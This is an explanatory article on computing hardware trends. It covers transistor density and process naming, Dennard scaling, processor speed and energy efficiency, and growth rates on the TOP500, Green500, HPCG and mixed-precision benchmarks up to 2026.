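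Later generations gained density in other ways, such as turning the transistor's channel into an upright fin, and the lengths stopped shrinking in proportion. Manufacturers still multiplied the number in the name by roughly 0.7 each generation, so "3 nm" is now a label for the generation after "5 nm".

Process names have shrunk faster than the spacing between transistors. The 4004 had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres, or one per square 72 micrometres wide, about seven times the chip's line width. Apple's A17, a 3 nm chip, has 183 million transistors per square millimetre, or one per square 74 nanometres wide. With the 4004's ratio of spacing to line width, the A17's process would be called 10 nm.

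Process names are also not comparable between companies. Intel's 10 nm process has a quoted density of 101 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 97 million for the 7 nm process of TSMC, the largest contract chip maker. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7" without making it denser.

### Quoted density and the density of real chips

Quoted densities avoid the problem with names but have their own. They describe a process, not a product, and usually cover only logic, the circuits that calculate. Intel's formula is a weighted average of two standard circuits:

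density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop / its area)

A NAND gate is a simple logic circuit with four transistors, and a flip-flop is a larger circuit that holds one bit between steps of a calculation. The formula leaves out SRAM, the fast memory that takes up much of a modern processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, arranged in a regular pattern that designers can pack very tightly. TSMC's 5 nm cell covers 0.021 square micrometres, which gives 286 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 171 million for logic. The cell in N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process, is the same size, so a designer who moves a chip from 5 nm to N3E can shrink its logic but not its SRAM.

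Flash memory has much higher transistor densities because manufacturers stack its cells. A Micron chip from 2022 has 4.9 billion transistors per square millimetre in 232 layers. Each layer has only about 21 million per square millimetre, fewer than a 16 nm logic process.

Real chips are less dense than the figures quoted for their processes because they also need wiring, external connections and room to remove heat. Apple's A14 achieved 78% of the quoted density of TSMC's 5 nm process. Among Intel's chips, the gap widened over time, with a Core i7 from 2008 reaching 84% of its process's quoted density and one from 2015 reaching 38%. Density can also differ between chips from the same process family. In 2022 NVIDIA sold a data-centre GPU with 98 million transistors per square millimetre and a gaming GPU with 125 million, both made in the same TSMC family.

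Dividing a transistor count by an area that covers fewer dies can distort density even more. TechPowerUp lists 58.2 billion transistors for the MI250X's two dies, but its listed area of 724 square millimetres is for only one. Dividing these figures gives 80 million transistors per square millimetre, twice the true density of 40 million. Packages that combine processes cause a related problem. AMD's datasheet for the MI350X lists both 3 nm and 6 nm silicon, so dividing the package's total transistor count by its total area would give an average that matches neither process.

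### Density growth since 2018

Three sets of figures can be compared over time without these errors. Apple's chips are similar products from one company. Cerebras's wafers always have the same area, so their transistor count grows only when density does. Intel's quoted process densities cover only logic.

| Series | Period | Million transistors per mm² | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple phone processors | 2013–2020 | 9.8 to 134 | 45% |
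| Apple phone processors | 2020–2023 | 134 to 183 | 11% |
| Cerebras wafers | 2020–2024 | 56 to 87 | 11% |
| Intel processes, quoted | 2008–2018 | 3.3 to 101 | 41% |
| Intel processes, quoted | 2018–2025 | 101 to 238 | 13% |

The recent periods are short, and each rate depends on two endpoints. Intel's 10 nm process reached large-scale production only in 2019, and using that date would make Intel's rates 36% before and 15% after. Still, density has recently grown by between 10% and 15% a year in all three series, which cover different products and two manufacturers. Burg and Ausubel found a doubling time of 33 months for 1973 to 2013, which corresponds to 29% a year.

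At 12% a year, density doubles about every six years. For the transistor count per package to keep doubling every two years, the area of silicon in each package would have to grow by 26% a year, doubling every three years. NVIDIA's Blackwell doubled the area once by adding a second die.

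## Processor speed and energy efficiency after transistors stopped getting faster

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were faster and needed less power, so a chip with more transistors was usually a faster chip. David House's 18-month version of Moore's law depended on this. Around 2004, clock speeds levelled off because faster chips would have produced too much heat to remove, but transistor counts kept growing.

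### Dennard scaling

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Transistors have to finish switching within each step, so faster transistors allow a faster clock. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to a transistor when its dimensions and its voltage shrink by the same factor. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling. If every length and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their previous values:

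1. The transistor's area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. The gate, the electrode that turns the transistor on and off, stores charge like a capacitor. Its capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it, so it falls to 0.49/0.7 = 0.7.
3. The charge needed to switch the transistor is capacitance times voltage, which falls to 0.49. The current that delivers this charge falls to 0.7, so switching takes 0.49/0.7 = 0.7 of the time. The clock can run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.
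4. The energy for each switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, which falls to 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.34.
5. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor uses 0.34 × 1.43 = 0.49 of its previous power.
6. Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the power per square millimetre does not change.

A chip of the same size would have twice as many transistors and run 43% faster without producing more heat. The square in step 4 matters most, making each switch almost three times as efficient in a single generation. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would double every 1.3 years.

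The industry followed this recipe loosely. Manufacturers kept many chips at 5 volts into the early 1990s, partly so they would work with existing components, then lowered the voltage to just over 1 volt in about a decade. It has stayed close to 1 volt since.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. To switch quickly, it needs a supply voltage well above the threshold, so designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold. But a small current leaks through a transistor even below its threshold, and this current grows tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts by which the threshold is lowered. At room temperature, 60 millivolts is the physical minimum for conventional transistors of any size. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 volts would therefore increase each transistor's leakage at least 30-fold, on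 a chip that also had twice as many transistors.

If the voltage stays the same while lengths shrink to 0.7, the calculation comes out very differently:

| Relative to the previous generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Same voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.0 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
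| Power per unit of area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.43 |

Even with the clock unchanged, the chip gives off 43% more heat per square millimetre. The designer can slow the clock, leave some transistors idle, or save power elsewhere. In 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, because of their heat. Its fastest Pentium 4 that year ran at 3.8 GHz (billion cycles per second). Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor could reach 6.2 GHz for short periods, an increase of about 2.5% a year.

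Manufacturers used the additional transistors to add more cores, each of which is a complete processor. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500, has a clock speed of 1.55 GHz, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It has 13.8 million cores and a theoretical peak of 2.74 exaflop/s, which equals 128 operations per core in each clock cycle. The Intel processor in TOP500's example of a peak calculation has almost the same clock speed but completes four operations per cycle.

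Extra cores help only with work that a programmer can divide. If a fraction p of a program can run on N cores at once, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Amdahl's law limits how much extra cores can speed up a program, because some of the work can't be divided among them. If 90% of the work can be divided, the program runs 4.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one, and at most ten times as fast on any number of cores. The work in LINPACK, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, divides extremely well, which is one reason supercomputers kept getting faster long after the gains for ordinary programs had slowed.

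### The speed of a single processor

The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson have tracked processor speed through successive editions of their textbook *Computer Architecture*. Their scale starts with the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1978, which counts as 1. The sixth edition (2019) gives these growth rates:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 |
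| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 |

Rising clock speeds account for most of the 52% annual growth in processor performance between 1986 and 2003. Clock speeds grew by almost 40% a year, and the remaining growth of about 9% a year (1.52/1.40 = 1.09) came from doing more work per cycle. Designers achieved this by using more transistors, for example to store data closer to the processor and to run several instructions at once. After 2003, clock speeds grew by less than 2% a year. Based on overall performance growth rates, a processor from 2018 was about nine times as fast as one from 2003. If performance had kept growing by 52% a year, it would have been more than 500 times as fast.

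The scores come from SPEC, an industry consortium that publishes sets of real programs, such as a compiler, for testing computers. A computer's score on each program is the time a reference machine takes divided by its own time, and its overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. Hennessy and Patterson use the integer programs, which work mainly with whole numbers, so their series measures something quite different from flop/s.

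SPEC replaces its programs every few years, as computers outgrow them, and each new version has its own scale. Hennessy and Patterson connect the versions with scaling factors. If a computer scores 200 on the old scale and 10 on the new one, the factor is 20, so a later computer that scores 15 on the new scale counts as 300 on the old one. This assumes that the ratio between the two versions is the same for every computer, which is only roughly true, since one design may suit the new programs better than another.

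An error in one of these factors affects every later value and distorts growth rates most over short periods. If the factor between the 2000 and 2006 versions were 10% too low, the true growth rate for 2003 to 2011 would be about 24.5% instead of 23%. Compiler writers have also learned to speed up particular SPEC programs, which can raise the scores without helping other software much. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall in annual growth from 52% to 3.5%.

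However, the 3.5% probably underestimates the current rate. It covers only three years, during which Intel, whose chips end the series, was held back by a delayed manufacturing process. AMD reports that its desktop processors did on average 13% more work per cycle in the 2022 generation than in the previous one, and another 16% more in the 2024 generation. Their top clock speed rose from 4.9 GHz in 2020 to 5.7 GHz in 2024. Multiplying these gains gives a 1.52-fold increase in a little under four years, or about 12% a year. AMD chose the programs used for its averages, and the figures are not directly comparable with Hennessy and Patterson's, but they suggest that single-processor speed is again growing at roughly its 2011 to 2015 rate.

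### Computations per kilowatt-hour since 1946

Energy efficiency data go back further than SPEC scores. *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009) begins its series with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer that the US War Department announced in 1946. For each machine, the paper divides the number of computations it could complete in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour.

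They took the speeds from a series by the economist William Nordhaus and included only computers whose power use had been measured. For early computers, most of the measurements came from surveys in the 1950s and 1960s. They measured some recent desktops and laptops themselves. When a machine had a power measurement but was not in Nordhaus's data, they estimated its speed from other benchmarks. They were willing to estimate speed but not power because they judged that estimating power would introduce a larger error.

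Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period, or grew 56% a year, according to a regression. This trend, which became known as Koomey's law, held surprisingly well across different technologies. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958, when computers used vacuum tubes, and every 1.49 years for personal computers from 1981 to 2009. Efficiency jumped during the change from tubes to transistors, then grew more slowly until the microprocessor arrived.

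Dennard scaling cannot explain the efficiency gains of the vacuum-tube years. Koomey and colleagues point out that designers of tube computers wanted to save power because heat made the tubes unreliable, and that the smaller tubes and lower currents that made these computers faster also reduced their power use.

The speed of personal computers doubled every 1.45 years, at nearly the same rate as their efficiency, so the power each one used at full load hardly changed. The number of PCs in use grew more than 50-fold between 1985 and 2008. If nothing else had changed, their total electricity use would have grown by about as much.

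In 2016 Koomey and Sam Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, re-examined the data and found that efficiency at full load had been doubling only about every 2.6 years since 2000. At that rate, 31% a year, efficiency grows about 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at the original rate. The slowdown began several years before Koomey's first report, but the regression in that report did not reveal it. By 2009 the slowdown would have left computers about five times less efficient than the old trend implied. That gap is small for a series covering more than sixty years, especially since the best and worst machines of a single recent year differed by a factor of two or three.

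#### Full load and typical use

The 1.57-year and 2.6-year figures both refer to computers running at full load, which most computers rarely do. Koomey and colleagues note that business servers were near full load only 5% to 15% of the time, and that the figures for desktops and laptops were similarly low. For these machines, most of the possible energy savings come from using less power while idle.

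A hypothetical laptop is busy 10% of the time, using 20 watts when busy and 5 watts when idle. Its average power is 6.5 watts. Cutting the idle power to 0.5 watts reduces the average to 2.45 watts, so the laptop does 2.7 times as much work per unit of energy, although its efficiency at full load is unchanged.

In 2014 AMD set itself a target of this kind, aiming to make its laptop processors 25 times as efficient in typical use by 2020. It reported a 31.7-fold improvement, a doubling every 1.2 years, and Koomey reviewed the data and agreed that AMD had exceeded its goal. The processors became about five times as fast, and their typical energy use fell to about a sixth. These gains are consistent with the slowdown at full load, but such gains cannot last. In the invented example, eliminating the remaining idle power would improve efficiency by only another factor of 1.2. Koomey expected that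 within about a decade energy use would again depend mainly on what computers consume while working.

Computers could in principle still become much more energy efficient. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers with electronic switching could become 10^11 times as efficient. Koomey and colleagues put the gain by 2009 at a factor of 40,000, which left a further factor of 2.5 million. Computers would reach Feynman's limit in about 2042 if efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, or in about 2064 if it doubled every 2.6 years.

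### The Green500

Koomey's series covers many kinds of computer. The Green500 covers only supercomputers but is more up to date. Since 2007 it has ranked them by their LINPACK speed divided by the power they use, in gigaflop/s per watt. LINPACK keeps a machine busy, so this is also a measure of efficiency at full load.

KAIROS, a small machine in Toulouse, led in energy efficiency in June 2026 at 73.28 gigaflop/s per watt. It had led with the same figure in November 2025, according to TOP500 (2025). The table compares it with earlier leaders.

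| Green500 list | Leader | Gigaflop/s per watt | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Shoubu (Japan) | 6.67 | – |
| June 2022 | Frontier test system (US) | 62.68 | 45% |
| June 2024 | JEDI (Germany) | 72.73 | 8% |
| June 2026 | KAIROS (France) | 73.28 | 0.4% |

Over the ten years from 2016, efficiency grew 11-fold, or 27% a year. This is a doubling every 2.9 years, close to what Koomey and Naffziger found. But almost all of the growth came before 2022. From June 2022 to June 2026, efficiency grew 4.0% a year, a rate that would take almost 18 years to double it.

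Other starting dates change these rates slightly. Starting from Shoubu's 7.03 gigaflop/s per watt in 2015 gives 24% a year instead of 27%. Starting from the November 2022 leader's 65.09 lowers the recent rate from 4.0% to 3.4%. The slowdown extends beyond first place. The third-best machine reached 69.1 in November 2024, according to TOP500 (2024), and 69.43 in June 2026.

A frontier series based on small machines overstates the efficiency of supercomputers as a whole. KAIROS ranked only 446th in the TOP500 for speed. JUPITER Booster, which uses the same NVIDIA chips on a far larger scale, achieves 63 gigaflop/s per watt, El Capitan 61 and LineShine 52. According to TOP500, efficiency tends to fall slightly as machines get bigger. But size may not be the main reason for the gap here, since dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power gives only about 66 gigaflop/s per watt, probably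 because its efficiency ranking comes from a separate run tuned for efficiency.

The Green500 also leaves out any machine whose owner does not report its power use. When Rao and Chien (2025) estimated the carbon footprint of the TOP500's machines in *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC*, they found surprisingly large gaps in power reporting among machines ranked 26th to 100th. They project that emissions from running the 500 machines will grow by 10.3% a year until 2030, because efficiency is improving too slowly to offset the growth in computing.

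The recent slowdown comes partly from a lack of new machines and partly from what chip makers now try to improve. Only 27 systems were new to the TOP500 in November 2026, a record low (TOP500, 2026).

### What 64-bit efficiency leaves out

LINPACK requires 64-bit arithmetic, while AI mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers take less energy because the chip moves fewer bits and needs a much smaller circuit to multiply them. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a common type of 16-bit number has 11, so the 64-bit multiplier is about 23 times as large.

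Some scientific calculations can use shorter numbers too. A benchmark called HPL-MxP sets much the same task as LINPACK but lets the computer do most of the work at low precision. The computer first finds an approximate solution, then calculates at high precision how far off it is, and uses the error to correct the solution. After a few rounds, the answer is as accurate as one from 64-bit arithmetic throughout. TOP500 lists both speeds:

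| Machine | LINPACK (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

LineShine is the fastest of the four at 64 bits, but El Capitan is twice as fast as LineShine on the mixed-precision benchmark. If El Capitan uses the same power for both benchmarks, its efficiency rises from 61 to about 560 gigaflop/s per watt. CHIE-4, a Japanese machine, has the highest ratio. It uses NVIDIA's B200, a newer chip than the ones in JUPITER and KAIROS.

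NVIDIA has been giving up 64-bit speed to make room for low-precision circuits, and *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025) suggests that the company could eventually lose its lead in the Green500 as a result. The H100 of 2022 has a peak speed of 67 teraflop/s at 64 bits and 990 at 16 bits, and uses 700 watts. The B200 of 2024 reaches about 40 teraflop/s at 64 bits and 2,250 at 16 bits, and uses 1,000 watts. Between the two chips, peak 16-bit speed per watt rose by about 60%, while peak 64-bit speed per watt fell by more than half. A supercomputer built from B200s would probably rank lower in the Green500 than one built from H100s.

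## The TOP500 list of supercomputers since 1993

TOP500 has ranked supercomputers by the same type of calculation since 1993, whereas SPEC has replaced its test programs several times. TOP500 publishes a new list every June and November, and the November 2026 list was the 68th. This makes it the longest consistent record of the speed of large computers, although it covers only machines whose owners choose to take part.

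### How a machine gets its score

The first list was an exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. Computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who brought the LINPACK benchmark to the project, told TOP500 in an interview that the first two lists drew partly on data from the internet, including a list of powerful computing sites that Gunter Ahrendt maintained. Later lists have relied entirely on submissions from the machines' owners and manufacturers.

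A LINPACK run solves n linear equations in n unknowns. The system is dense, meaning that almost none of the coefficients are zero. Solving it takes about (2/3)n³ + 2n² operations, so

LINPACK speed = ((2/3)n³ + 2n²) / running time

The owner chooses n, the number of equations. With 24 million equations, the coefficients fill 4.6 petabytes (10^15 bytes) of memory, and the run takes 9.2 × 10^21 operations, or about two and a half hours at 1 exaflop/s. Larger problems give better scores because the number of operations grows with the cube of n, while the amount of data grows only with the square of n. In this example, the machine performs 16 million operations for every coefficient, so its arithmetic circuits rarely wait for data. The rules forbid algorithms that need fewer operations, since the score would then count operations the machine had not performed.

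Ranking machines by theoretical peak would change the order at the top of the TOP500 list. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a peak of 2,821 petaflop/s, slightly above the 2,736 of LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. But LineShine achieves 80% of its peak on LINPACK and El Capitan only 64%, so LineShine ranks first with 2,198 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 1,809. Aurora, in fourth place, achieves 51%.

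*Green HPC* (2024) documents a long decline in this percentage among first-placed machines and links it to their increasingly complex designs. LineShine is an exception with an unusually simple design. It uses only one type of processor, with no GPUs or other accelerators, so a program doesn't have to pass work between different kinds of chip.

### Growth since 1993

Most studies of the list use three series: the combined speed of all 500 machines, the speed of the fastest machine, and the speed of the 500th, which is the minimum speed needed to make the list.

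| List | Sum of all 500 | First machine | 500th machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.17 teraflop/s | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 0.4 gigaflop/s |
| November 2015 | 420 petaflop/s | 33.9 petaflop/s | 0.204 petaflop/s |
| November 2020 | 2,430 petaflop/s | 442 petaflop/s | 1.32 petaflop/s |
| June 2026 | 18,740 petaflop/s | 2,198 petaflop/s | 2.66 petaflop/s |
| November 2026 | 19,570 petaflop/s | 2,198 petaflop/s | 2.86 petaflop/s |

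The endpoint method gives these growth rates:

| Period | Sum | First machine | 500th machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 – November 2015 | 77% | 81% | 80% |
| November 2015 – November 2020 | 42% | 67% | 45% |
| November 2020 – November 2026 | 42% | 31% | 14% |

For the first 22 years, the list's performance series grew at similar rates. Since 2020, the combined performance of all 500 machines has doubled every two years, while the performance of the 500th machine has doubled every 5.4 years.

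Ending the last period in June 2026 instead of November changes its growth rates slightly, to 44% for the sum, 33% for the first machine and 13% for the 500th. The first machine did not change in that half-year, which lowered its average growth rate.

Growth averaged about 80% a year up to 2015, but it slowed during that period. In the list's early years, *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* (Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues) described the growth in performance over the previous half-century as "very steady and continuous". By 2015 the list's compilers had identified a break in 2008 in the growth of the 500th-ranked machine's speed. *Supercomputing Trends* (Burt, 2015) reports that this speed grew 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year after that. At 90% a year, speed doubles every 13 months.

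Growth in the list's total speed slowed later. Burt dates this slowdown to the two years before November 2015, and *Green HPC* puts it in the second half of 2013. Horst Simon, another of the compilers, told TOP500 that he first became convinced in 2012 of a slowdown. Simon also used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to show that the largest machines accounted for a growing share of the list's total speed. This may be why the total kept growing at its old rate for several years after growth in the 500th machine's speed had slowed.

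The series for the 500th machine seems to have another break around 2019. Speed at that rank grew 54% a year over the four years to November 2019, when it reached 1.14 petaflop/s, and 14% a year over the next seven years. The table's 45% for 2015 to 2020 averages four fast years and one slow one.

The growth rate of the top-ranked machine's performance depends heavily on the dates chosen, because the top performance stays flat for years and then jumps. China's Tianhe-2 led six lists in a row, from June 2013 to November 2015, with 33.9 petaflop/s. From Tianhe-2 to Japan's Fugaku, the leader in November 2020, performance grew 67% a year if measured from November 2015 and 41% a year if measured from June 2013.

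*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) concludes that growth since 2013 "fits exactly Moore's law", while Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, writes that supercomputing has fallen behind a doubling every two years. The 2025 paper's claim holds for the combined performance of all 500 machines, and Morgan's holds for the machines ranked first and 500th.

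### Why one list gives three growth rates

The 500th machine moves up only when new machines push older ones off the list. In June 2026 the 100th machine had a speed of 21.85 petaflop/s and the 500th had 2.66. Between those ranks, speed fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank^1.31. The November list had 27 new machines. If all 27 entered above the bottom and nothing else changed, the machine that had ranked 473rd would become the new 500th, with a speed of

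2.66 × (500/473)^1.31 ≈ 2.86 petaflop/s

ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ("The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise", 2026) gives the actual figure as 2.857. With 100 new machines, the same calculation gives a six-month rise of 34% instead of 7%. The speed of the 500th machine is therefore a better measure of how many new machines owners submit than of how good those machines are.

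TOP500 calls 27 the lowest number of new machines ever "by a wide margin", down from 45 a year earlier. Turnover was already among the lowest in November 2019, when the new 500th machine had been 400th six months before, so about 100 machines must have entered above it. The minimum speed rose only 12%, whereas 100 new machines would raise it 34% on today's list, so many machines at the bottom of the 2019 list must have had nearly the same speed.

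The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggests that many of China's entries came from Chinese internet companies and their suppliers, which ran LINPACK on separate sections of large commercial clusters and submitted each section as a supercomputer. China had 37 machines on the list in July 2015, 109 that November and 227 in November 2019. By November 2026 it had 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

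These entries probably kept the 500th machine's growth high before 2019, and their disappearance probably exaggerated the slowdown afterwards. If China still had 200 more machines on the list, all faster than the one now ranked 300th, that machine would rank 500th, with about 5.5 petaflop/s. By a rough calculation, growth since 2020 would then be 27% a year instead of 14%. Even on this generous assumption, most of the fall from 54% would remain.

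Most of the list's total performance comes from its fastest machines. If speed falls smoothly between the 100th and 500th ranks, the slowest 400 machines contribute about 3 exaflop/s, or 15% of the total. Only two machines were faster than 100 petaflop/s in November 2020, compared with 27 in November 2026. Over the same period, the average machine went from 3.7 times as fast as the 500th to almost 14 times as fast.

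A single purchase can also substantially increase the sum. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the sum rose 25%, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, and LineShine accounted for 59% of the increase. Over the next six months, when no machine of that size joined the list, the sum rose only 4.4%.

Very large machines are only part of the explanation. Without the five fastest machines on each list, the sum still grew about 40% a year between November 2020 and November 2026. Growth has been fastest among the top hundred or so machines, while the rest of the list has fallen behind.

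### Chips, replacement and budgets

The Next Platform attributes the break in 2008 mainly to the end of Dennard scaling. The timing is plausible, because clock speeds levelled off around 2004 and large machines take years to plan and build. But this explanation fits the later breaks less well, since clock speeds had already been flat for years by 2013.

Computing centres replace their machines less often partly because chips are improving more slowly. If a centre replaces its machine once the same money buys five times the speed, it will do so every two and a half years when speed per dollar grows 90% a year, but only every six years when it grows 30%. With the same budget and policy, the centre then submits fewer than half as many machines to the list.

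If every list had the same number of new machines, the average stay, in lists, would be 500 divided by that number. With 100 new machines per list, a machine would stay for an average of five lists, or two and a half years. With 27, the average would be more than nine years, but the real average is shorter because turnover has only recently fallen so low.

In 2019 The Next Platform also suspected that many buyers were waiting to see how the first exascale machines (at least 1 exaflop/s) turned out before choosing a design. It expected turnover to recover briefly once those machines arrived. Five machines now exceed 1 exaflop/s on LINPACK, yet turnover is lower than ever, so postponed purchases cannot be the main reason for the decline.

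Morgan thinks the slowdown has much more to do with budgets than with technology. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) estimates that if the old trend had continued, the largest machine would have a peak of about 8 exaflop/s, the combined performance of all 500 machines would be twice as high, and a machine would need more than 10 petaflop/s to make the list.

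A machine with a peak of 8 exaflop/s is possible. With El Capitan's technology it would use about 84 megawatts, and AI companies already run clusters that use more. Morgan is right that a government willing to pay could return the top-ranked machine to its old trend.

When chips improved quickly, a supercomputing centre could double its speed every year or so with the same budget and electricity supply. Flat budgets were therefore enough to sustain fast growth in the 1990s, but they no longer are. The energy efficiency of the best machines has risen only about 4% a year since 2022, so a centre that wants twice the speed now needs nearly twice the power. This makes it hard to separate technical from financial explanations for changes in the growth rate.

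Money has also gone to systems outside the list. The list's organisers said that growth has moved to "AI factories", a remark first reported by Network World and cited by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. Few AI factories appear on the list, though Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system, is in seventh place.

### Better chips or bigger machines

A supercomputer's speed equals its power use times its energy efficiency. It also equals the number of cores times the speed of each core. TOP500 does not publish prices, but power use and core counts give some idea of how much of the growth came from building larger machines.

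| | Fugaku (first in 2020) | El Capitan | LineShine (first in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK speed (petaflop/s) | 442 | 1,809 | 2,198 |
| Power (megawatts) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| Gigaflop/s per watt | 14.8 | 60.9 | 52.1 |
| Cores (million) | 7.6 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Gigaflop/s per core | 58 | 160 | 159 |

From Fugaku to LineShine, speed rose 5.0-fold, power 1.4-fold and efficiency 3.5-fold. Better efficiency therefore contributed about 25% a year, and higher power about 6%, to the 33% annual growth in the top-ranked machine's speed up to June 2026 (1.25 × 1.06 ≈ 1.33).

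El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku (2020) and uses slightly less power, so its entire advantage comes from more efficient technology. LineShine, which set the new record in 2026, is 15% less efficient than El Capitan but 22% faster because it uses 42% more power.

LineShine has about as many chips as El Capitan. At 304 cores per processor, its core count implies 45,360 processors. El Capitan's core count implies about 45,000 AMD MI300A chips, each of which combines a processor and a GPU. Cozma (2026) reports in *TOP500 at ISC'26* that each LineShine processor has a peak of 60.3 teraflop/s and uses 690 watts. Together the processors would use 31 megawatts, about three-quarters of the machine's total. US export controls prevented the Shenzhen centre from buying American GPUs, and it made up for lower efficiency by using more electricity.

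Size seems to have played a larger role when judged by core counts for the whole list. The average machine had 145,465 cores in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020) and 305,354 in June 2026, an increase of 14% a year. The list's total performance grew 44% a year over that period, so speed per core must have grown 26% a year (1.14 × 1.26 ≈ 1.44).

This split is less reliable than the one by power, because the amount of hardware in a core varies. TOP500 counts each streaming multiprocessor on a GPU as one core, although it contains many arithmetic units. The number of machines with GPUs or other accelerators rose from 149 to 277 between the two lists. When a centre replaces ordinary processors with GPUs, its speed per core can rise even if neither type of chip has improved.

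Power would be a better measure for the whole list, but many owners do not report it. Efficiency has improved since 2020, when TOP500 calculated that a machine with the best efficiency of the time would need 38 megawatts to reach 1 exaflop/s, not counting the extra hardware needed to connect so many parts. JUPITER Booster, in Germany, now reaches 1 exaflop/s with 15.8 megawatts.

### How the record has grown on other benchmarks

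LINPACK is unusually easy to run fast because it uses each number from memory in so many operations. Many scientific programs work instead with sparse systems, in which nearly all coefficients are zero. In a weather model, for example, the air at one point directly affects only neighbouring points, so each equation involves only a few unknowns.

Dongarra, Michael Heroux and others developed the HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) benchmark to represent such programs. It uses the conjugate gradient method to solve a sparse system of equations, improving an approximate solution step by step. Each equation has at most 27 non-zero coefficients, and the computer typically performs just one multiplication and one addition each time it fetches a coefficient. Performance on HPCG therefore depends much more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed.

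| Machine | LINPACK (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Fugaku has fallen to ninth place on LINPACK but is still third on HPCG, ahead of Frontier and Aurora, two exascale machines that beat it on LINPACK. JUPITER Booster, a third exascale machine that beats it on LINPACK, has not submitted an HPCG result. Fugaku's processors have fast memory relative to their arithmetic speed. Each can read about 0.3 bytes from memory for every operation at peak speed, compared with less than 0.1 bytes for the chips in El Capitan.

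LineShine drops to fourth on the mixed-precision benchmark, HPL-MxP, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes its modest result to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

The choice of benchmark affects growth rates even more than rankings. Fugaku held the record on all three benchmarks in November 2020, which makes them easy to compare:

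| Benchmark | Record, November 2020 | Record, June 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG | 16.0 petaflop/s | 22.0 petaflop/s | 6% |
| LINPACK | 442 petaflop/s | 2,198 petaflop/s | 33% |
| HPL-MxP | 2,000 petaflop/s | 16,700 petaflop/s | 46% |

Fugaku's large lead in 2020 makes the HPCG growth rate look lower than it should. The second-best HPCG result rose from 2.93 petaflop/s in 2020 to 17.4 in 2026, or 38% a year. The combined results of the five best machines, which are less sensitive to one exceptional design, grew 23% a year on HPCG and 47% on LINPACK.

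Among the best machines, HPCG results have grown only half as fast as LINPACK results. Chip designers have improved arithmetic more quickly than memory, and LINPACK scores reflect nearly all of the improvement in arithmetic. This is a problem for *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, which treats the growth in LINPACK speed as purely a result of technology and therefore expects similar trends on other benchmarks, including HPCG.

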